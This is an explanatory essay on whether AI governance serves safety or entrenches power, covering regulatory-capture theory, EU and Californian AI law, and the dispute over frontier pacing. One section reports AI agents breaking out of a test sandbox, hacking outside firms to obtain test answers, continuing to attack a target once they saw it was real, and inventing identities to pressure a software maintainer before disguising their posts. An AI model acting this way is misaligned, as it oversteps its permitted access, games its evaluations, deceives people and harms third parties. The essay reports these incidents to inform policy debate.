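# Is AI governance about safety or about power? The arguments and the evidence

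## What the question means and what would count as evidence

AI governance is the body of laws, standards, export controls, government testing and company commitments that constrain how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments and companies mostly justify it as protection against harm. Some of that harm is everyday and affects individuals, such as hiring discrimination, fraud or wrongly denied benefits. Some would be catastrophic, causing mass casualties or comparable damage, for example through biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. Critics reply that the rules mainly protect those who already hold power, either the leading AI companies or the strongest states. Some defenders partly agree and argue that safety requires limiting power.

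The dispute intensified again at the end of November 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would bind both Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, and its competitors. It would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work on their premises. They would also face limits on how fast they could use AI to build better AI, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

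VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had pleaded for strict limits on the same day. They took the pleas at face value, as admissions that the builders do not trust themselves to control what they are making. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry was steering regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column but added that the companies might just want to cement their market position and block new competitors.

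The essay alone cannot show which reading is right. Executives who fear what they are building would ask for outside evaluators, but so might executives whose company already has them, as Amodei says Anthropic does.

### Purpose, effect and benefit

Much of the argument treats three questions as one: what the makers of a rule intend, what the rule does, and who gains from it. Drug regulation shows how much the answers can differ. The US Food and Drug Administration makes companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it. This requirement is meant to protect patients, and on balance it may well do so, but it is expensive, and large established firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) credits the economist Sam Peltzman with this point and a second example. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010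 aimed to make American banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

A rule can therefore serve safety and power at once. For example, it may prevent harm while a large company profits from it.

There can also be more than one intention behind a law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a page on the EU's main AI law, presents the law as protection for people, who often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. Someone who loses a job or a public benefit, for example, may be unable to tell whether the decision was unfair. The page also promotes the law as one that "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

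### Whose power

People who say that AI governance is about containing power have at least three different things in mind.

In the most common version, the rules keep newcomers from challenging incumbents, the companies that already lead a market. Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill on this ground in October 2026. The draft set a compute threshold, counting a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but expected the threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley "eventually". As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can train models above a fixed threshold, so a rule that burdens only the largest companies today may burden startups in a few years.

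States can also use rules to keep rivals, or their own citizens, from challenging them. The clearest example is export controls, which legally restrict the supply of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Amodei's essay is mostly about accidents and misuse, but it also argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and it calls for the United States to maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety. Governments can use similar authority at home to decide what a chatbot may tell the public.

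Others mean limiting the leading companies rather than protecting them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

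These claims need different evidence, and they can conflict. A licence that only five companies can afford would restrict those five while keeping other companies out. Breaking up a leading American developer would reduce private power in the United States but might benefit a rival government.

### The rules in force in December 2026

The rules that people are arguing about are patchier than the heat of the argument suggests.

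- In the European Union, the AI Act already bans certain practices and sets duties for general-purpose models, but its rules for high-risk systems wait until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, on the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).
- The US federal government has no general statute on frontier models and relies on executive action, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which by Amodei's account advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry.
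- Some American states have acted on their own, above all California, whose SB 53 of 2025 makes large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk.
- US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, through several revisions.
- China has since August 2023 held providers of public generative AI services responsible for the content those services produce, political content included, and since September 2025 has required labels on AI-generated material.
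- International bodies have produced mostly voluntary commitments, among them the safety pledges that leading developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

The American part of this list is the most likely to change. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that the president, whose administration prefers a light touch, could still veto any bill they pass.

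### Theories of why regulation exists

The older account, the public-interest theory, holds that governments regulate to correct market failures, as Carrigan and Coglianese put it in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A market fails when the people who make a decision do not bear all the harm it causes. A developer that releases a model too early, for instance, collects the revenue while strangers suffer much of the damage from any attack the model makes possible. If the theory holds for AI, rules should appear where such damage is likely and should generally be more burdensome where the danger is greater.

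In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He started from the power to coerce, the one resource that a state does not share with even its most powerful citizens. Companies can use that power in several ways, and control over the entry of rivals is often worth more to them than cash. His example was American oil import quotas, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. Refiners preferred the quotas to a subsidy, which they would have had to share with every new entrant. Voters put up with such arrangements because they cannot decide each question separately. They give their representatives wide discretion, and few of them will study oil quotas. Stigler's general hypothesis was that every industry with enough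 political power will seek to control entry.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. The test was a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of state roads with a high-quality surface)

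Farmers with trucks wanted generous weight limits. Railways had less reason to press for strict limits in states where rail hauls were long, because trucks threatened them less there. Good roads could take heavier loads. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the expected effect and together explained about half of the variation in limits between states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from zero.

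The figures support the usual lesson that railways shaped the limits. But the limits for smaller trucks were also related to the road variable, which stood for the public's worry about damage to its highways. Stigler conceded that the causation might run the other way, since states where trucks mattered more would build better roads. Even so, this founding case of capture theory looks like a rule that responded to several interests at once. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

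Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how public-spirited and self-interested groups come to support the same regulation. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, Yandle found that some companies feared the removal of costly rules, which he had expected them to welcome. The paper's title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Regulators are also content because a uniform ban is easy to administer. According to Yandle, such efforts succeed best where there is a real public concern whose "solution" moves resources from one group to another.

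In the AI version, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and leading developers the bootleggers. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues along these lines that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, because a few large companies reap the benefits while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. But even if developers support a rule out of self-interest, the campaigners may still be right about the risks. Opponents of a rule can be self-interested too. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), doubt the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture, which seem to serve the accusers' own interests.

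### Too much rule or too little

Stigler had in mind what is now called entry-barrier capture, which produces rules that burden newcomers more than established firms. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that most of the plausible cases of recent decades are instead corrosive capture, in which companies weaken, delay or prevent rules that would benefit the public. One method is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

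The two kinds of capture should produce opposite evidence. Entry-barrier capture should show up as large companies asking for stricter rules, small ones paying disproportionately, and fewer new competitors. Corrosive capture should show up as requests for exemptions, higher thresholds, postponements and voluntary codes, followed by thin enforcement. Both can happen in one industry, since startups and incumbents want different things and a company can support one bill while weakening another. But critics need to specify which kind of capture they see in each rule, because if they treat every strict rule as a barrier and every lax one as corrosion, no evidence could count against their theory.

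Informed outsiders have worried more about corrosion. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, though most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The sample is small, and interviews from almost three years ago cannot show what has happened since.

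### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture far too readily. Stigler had argued that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". This treats intention, effect and benefit as one question, and it nearly always leads to a finding of capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some. They set three requirements for diagnosing capture instead.

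An accuser must first offer a defensible account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong. This is already hard for AI. In 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, people named 14 distinct goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk and someone who cares mainly about competition can disagree about whether the public lost anything from the same licensing rule.

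The accuser must next show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing a motive is not enough, nor is showing that the industry benefited, since it may have benefited by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well.

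In May 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its high-risk rules. The European Parliament's briefing gives one official reason: the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026. A delay that saves companies money would fit either corrosive capture or slow committees. To choose between these explanations, one needs to know who pressed for the delay and whether it would have happened without that pressure.

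This is a demanding standard, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may lead them to miss real cases. Their closest example to a textbook case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed a single new trunk airline since the Board was created in 1938. Even there, they find it hard to prove that the industry acted deliberately and effectively. Lobbying happens largely in private, so full proof will seldom be available for AI rules that are only a year or two old. The sensible response is to say which of the three parts is missing and lower one's confidence accordingly.

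They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where the industry has bent the rule but the public still gains from having it. The distinction matters for AI because people often allege capture to argue against having any rules. If the capture is weak, repealing the rule makes the public worse off, and the remedy is to fix the rule.

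This framework leaves out a large part of the dispute. Carpenter and Moss wrote about industries that get the state to serve their purposes, but a government may also write AI rules to gain an advantage over a rival country or its critics at home. No one has captured such a government, so the evidence has to come from what it does with its authority rather than from lobbying.

### Five tests

Five questions bring these standards to bear on particular AI rules.

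1. Who asked for the rules? The answer bears on whether industry acted, which is the part of a capture claim that accusers most often leave out. Public statements are weak evidence, because a company can praise regulation in an essay and fight the bill in committee. Positions on actual legislative text, and money spent for or against it, tell more.

2. Who pays for them? The useful measure is cost relative to a company's size. A heavier relative burden on small firms would fit entry-barrier capture, but it is not inevitable. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 per cent, because small firms carry more weight in politics than in the market.

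3. Whom do they exempt? An exemption for small developers counts against the entry-barrier story. So does one for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, although a large company that publishes its models may have lobbied for it. Exemptions for armies, police and intelligence services raise a different suspicion, that governments want to restrain everyone but themselves.

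4. How do governments use the powers they gain? If safety is the purpose, officials should apply the same published criteria to friendly and unfriendly companies, and courts should be able to check them. Trading a safety restriction away for a commercial concession would suggest another purpose, as would using it to punish a critic.

5. Does harm fall? A rule that prevents nothing has a poor claim to be about safety, whatever its authors intended. Everyday harms are frequent enough to count, at least in principle, so one can compare places or periods with and without a rule. Catastrophes are too rare for that, and a few quiet years would be likely with or without regulation. The available evidence is indirect: whether third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models or audit developers' safety practices, find dangerous flaws, and whether developers then fix the model or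 hold it back.

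## The case that AI rules exist to prevent harm

Defenders of AI rules argue, mostly on economic grounds, that even a well-meaning developer in a competitive market will spend less on safety than the public would want, and that law can narrow the gap.

### Why a market would supply too little safety

To economists, a company takes enough care if it pays for every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Liability law encourages this by making companies pay for the damage they cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the ways this incentive can fail and finds several of them among frontier AI developers.

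The best-known weakness of liability law is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose a model enables an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. For $500 million a year, the developer could cut the yearly chance of the attack from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That would save society an expected $1 billion a year (0.1 per cent of $1 trillion), twice what it costs. But it would save the developer only $100 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will not do it. The developer has even less reason to spend the money if courts blame only the attacker, or if it expects a government bailout.

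Safety research and reputation pose similar problems. Competitors can use the results of a company's safety research without paying for them. Trout argues that a serious AI accident, like the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the careless company would bear only part of the loss.

Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, which makes it hard for them to correct some of this by choosing safer products. Economists call this a lemons problem, after George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will not pay extra for quality, and sellers of good cars leave the market. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to personal data, where the usual remedies are disclosure and certification, and warns that a notice helps only if people read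 it. With AI models, reading the notice would not be enough. A hospital that buys a chatbot has no way to check whether the underlying model could help someone design a pathogen, and it has little commercial reason to care.

Trout sees much less need for correction in ordinary product accidents and small risks, because customers notice when a product fails them and buy elsewhere. The case for rules is strongest for catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. It also extends to some everyday harms, such as hiring software wrongly rejecting an applicant, because the employer is the customer and the applicant has no part in the sale.

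Competition makes all of this worse. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued that rivalry rewards speed, so each company may invest less in safety than it would without competitors, even if all of them would prefer a safer industry. It proposed that companies cooperate, each acting responsibly on the understanding that the others would too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise describes industry self-regulation as having a good equilibrium and a bad one. On that view, companies can restrain themselves voluntarily for a while, but only as long as they all trust each other, and mandatory minimum standards remove the need for that trust.

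Voluntary restraint has a mixed record, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold, so they added safeguards as a precaution, as their published safety frameworks intended. But the frameworks vary widely and rarely contain explicit numerical limits on risk, and there are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow them. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

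OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company judges whether its own safeguards are adequate. In the version the report describes, if a model has "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI halts further development until safeguards and security meet a matching standard. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating for hacking and launched it in November 2026. The safeguards may well be adequate, but OpenAI had a commercial interest in deciding that they were.

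People who accept every step of the argument can still disagree about the remedy. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that governments should make frontier developers insure against catastrophes. Others would use the same premises to argue for stricter liability, taxes or licensing.

### How legal duties follow hazards

On its face, the EU's AI Act does what the public-interest theory predicts. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers and imposes heavier duties where the danger is greater.

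| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | A ban |
| High risk | Hiring, credit scoring, access to public benefits, safety components of regulated products | Risk management, checks on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
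| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | None |

The Act's tiers are based on how AI is used. This works well for everyday harm but badly for general-purpose models, because the same model can draft a letter or plan an attack on a power station. The Act therefore sets separate duties for those models. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A 2025 code of practice gives more detail, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as guidance for meeting these obligations.

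California's SB 53 is narrower and deals almost entirely with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must publish risk frameworks, follow them, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

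California law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but this protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have to rely on other laws. Large developers must give the covered staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

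These duties mainly address the lemons problem by requiring developers to tell outsiders what they have promised and what has gone wrong. SB 53 does not make a developer pay for the harm its model does to strangers or let the state stop a release.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with transparency rules and adding stricter ones later. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers. Transparency rules would produce the evidence needed to write better ones. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough to require testing, as is done for aircraft, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under this proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Whatever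 Amodei's stake in such rules, the reasoning is easy to check against events, because it implies that demands for regulation will rise as evidence of danger accumulates.

Lawmakers have addressed everyday harms in a more familiar way, by responding to victims. California passed SB 243 in 2025, after parents sued chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine at least every three hours. The federal Take It Down Act, also passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim's request. Voluntary frameworks would have been a poor substitute for this act. The *International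 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they put less emphasis on non-consensual intimate imagery than on other risks.

There is no good count of such harms. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 148 entries between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The catalogue depends on what people notice and report, so it shows that harms are common but can't be used to measure their rate.

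Voters seem to want rules too. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. This makes it hard to argue that only industry wants regulation. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular law, because few respondents will have had one in mind.

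### What tests have found

The best evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe concerns its ability to hack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests this ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

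Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes the release as part of the motivation for President Trump's June 2026 order, which set up voluntary classified testing of new models for up to 30 days. This sequence fits well with the view that AI rules exist to prevent harm, since the administration had resisted regulation and acted only after the danger became concrete.

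AISI then built a much harder range, called Zero Energy. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, the aim was to find out whether models could discover their own way into a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the models to find, and this one had none. The range took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the institute's chief executive expected it to hold for much longer than it did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported these results:

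| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

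The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because no defenders were watching the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the results describe what someone who had stolen a model or got around its safeguards could do, not what an ordinary subscriber could do.

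GPT-6 Astra also fails against some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, found that it solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Still, a model that can break into a hardened network for $168 is a hazard, and most of the people it could hurt are not OpenAI's customers.

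### Agents that acted outside their instructions

In the summer of 2026, evidence began to come from real networks rather than simulated ones. In the first case, OpenAI models undergoing a test used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says they were inside its systems for about four and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

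The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Another kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had missed.

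AISI had its own incident when it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Most were part of one attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer and, when challenged, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. Some of the task descriptions were faulty and made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, which probably encouraged the agents, but some misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

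A victim exposed the first incident, and a government institute reported the third, which was its own, and described the mistakes it had made. These disclosures fit poorly with the idea that the incidents were a publicity stunt, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

It is less clear what the incidents imply about AI in ordinary use. All of them happened in hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and AISI cannot say when its agent understood it was acting in the real world. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, though it has an interest in that reading. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that possible confusion about what was real offers little reassurance, and points out that at one stage the AISI agent carried on after realising it was on "real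 GitHub", the site that hosted the project.

The economic argument depends less on the models' state of mind than on who bore the damage. Hugging Face, the companies that Claude broke into and the volunteer maintainer had not agreed to any of these tests. At least two of Anthropic's victims did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

### From a hazard to a rule

A real hazard justifies some regulation, but it doesn't show that a particular rule would address that hazard. The summer's incidents are a good way to test whether a rule would.

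SB 53 was written to get AI accidents reported, but on a plain reading it may not have required a report of the most striking ones so far. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The AISI agent deceived a stranger rather than its developer. The OpenAI escape comes closer to meeting the definition, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception.

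The White House's voluntary framework has a different gap. Transformer reports that it does not call for safety tests before a company uses a model internally, although the OpenAI and Anthropic models caused harm before or outside any public release. The Brennan Center doubts that the agencies responsible for testing can do it well, since the administration has cut a third of the staff at one of them, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. Because the testing itself caused the harm in these cases, rules that require more testing would also have to cover how testers contain and monitor the models.

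Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, addressed containment failures. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, credits it for this and for its security provisions, but objects that outside evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or official standards to meet. Developers could then shop for the cheapest and least demanding audit, and the public would find the auditor as hard to judge as the model. The government could block a dangerous release only by persuading a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer and its users. According to one of the bill's critics, the bill does not require the court to weigh the harm of allowing the release. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, would require evaluators to hold a licence.

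## The case that safety rules protect leading companies from competition

Licensing can keep dangerous products off the market, but it also lets officials turn competitors away. Free-market critics of AI regulation expect safety rules to shut out startups and developers who publish their models, and many suspect that the leading companies want this.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, made the best-known version of the argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, and described the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He expected them to get what they wanted, as he thought the big banks had after the 2008 financial crisis.

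That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a few companies would control AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had already criticised Microsoft's proposal to license powerful models and the data centres behind them.

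### How a safety rule could become a barrier

On this theory, safety rules can protect leading companies without any conspiracy. Sincere advocates persuade the public that a danger exists, and officials then have to write rules for a technology they understand much less well than its makers do. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that officials in this position find it hard not to defer to the companies, even if nobody is corrupt. The companies naturally recommend what they already do, such as publishing a risk framework and paying for outside audits.

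Such duties cost a small company almost as much as a large one. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a startup with a $20 million budget would spend half of it, and investors might decide not to fund the startup.

Free-market critics disagree among themselves about liability. In his column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), Erick Erickson objects that Amodei asked for transparency and audits in September but did not mention product liability. He argues that liability would cost Anthropic more than a startup because it grows with what a product does. This seems right for companies that control their products. But someone who has published a model cannot take it back, and could owe damages for misuse they had no way to prevent.

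The US Civil Aeronautics Board is the favourite precedent of both the critics and Erickson. It never approved a new trunk airline, meaning one that flew the main long-distance routes. From 1938, an airline needed a certificate from the Board to fly between states, and had to show that the public needed its service. Airlines already flying the route could dispute this at the hearing. The Board also controlled fares, so airlines could not easily undercut each other. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas did not need the Board's permission, and they charged much less for comparable trips. Congress ended the system in 1978.

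The precedent is a good argument against letting a regulator decide how many AI companies the market needs, but a weaker one against safety rules. By 1978 a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, had been in charge of air safety for twenty years, and Congress left its powers in place. New airlines could then enter the market, but they still had to show that their aircraft and crews were fit to fly. An AI regulator could likewise assess only whether a model is dangerous. It might still keep newcomers out if its tests were very expensive, or so vague that officials could fail any company they chose.

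### Other industries might capture the regulator

Like AI companies, industries that advanced AI could threaten have a reason to influence an AI regulator. Ball lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among these industries, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator of frontier AI would give them all one place to lobby.

They could ask for rules that make AI less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work. Lawyers would catch some mistakes, but they would also keep charging for work that clients no longer needed them to do. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, and fears that a supposedly technical agency would settle them out of public view.

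In this version of the capture argument, AI companies are the victims. Ball writes that in recent decades technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's account.

Ball still favours some governance of frontier AI, and proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball hopes that competition between the certifiers would make any one of them less worth capturing. The danger is that developers could pick the most lenient certifier, a problem that critics also found in Anthropic's draft bill. Ball includes safeguards against this, but much would depend on how well the government used them.

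### The open-weight objection

The entry-barrier argument is strongest for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block accounts. Ball notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. They also cannot guarantee that safeguards stay in place, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. A law that required monitoring or permanent safeguards could therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, even if it applied to all developers. Customers would lose an important alternative to paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

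Critics would rather punish misuse and strengthen defences. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the debate of November 2023, explains their position with a deliberately glib analogy, in which a society that has just invented the hammer can either license every buyer or sell hammers freely, outlaw assault and pay for police. At the time, the critics were objecting to President Biden's executive order. They called its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP an arbitrary limit on new models, although it only triggered duties to report to the government. The hammer analogy is also less apt now, because police can deal with people who hit each other with hammers, but a model that can hack as well as GPT-6.2 Astra lets one person attack many targets at once.

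In July 2026, David Sacks objected to labelling Chinese models as tainted by intellectual property theft, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He said the label would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI. He pointed out that two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had further trained the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 on their own data, which they could do without sending any data to China. Sacks considered the allegations of theft unproven. If they turned out to be true, the label would be accurate, even though it would also benefit Anthropic.

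Some open-weight developers are large. Erickson names Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, as the competitor with the most to lose from an approval process, and puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also holds for hacking, anyone may be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by around March 2027. This supports both sides of the argument, because it suggests that restricting closed models would only briefly delay access to this capability, and it also makes publishing weights a much more serious decision than it was in 2023.

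### The dispute over pacing

All of this was fairly abstract until the leading companies began to discuss slowing down together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter came from employees rather than the companies, and it did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

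Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, so its development could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a group of agents could do when pursuing the wrong goal. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

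The essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this whether or not others followed.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
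3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

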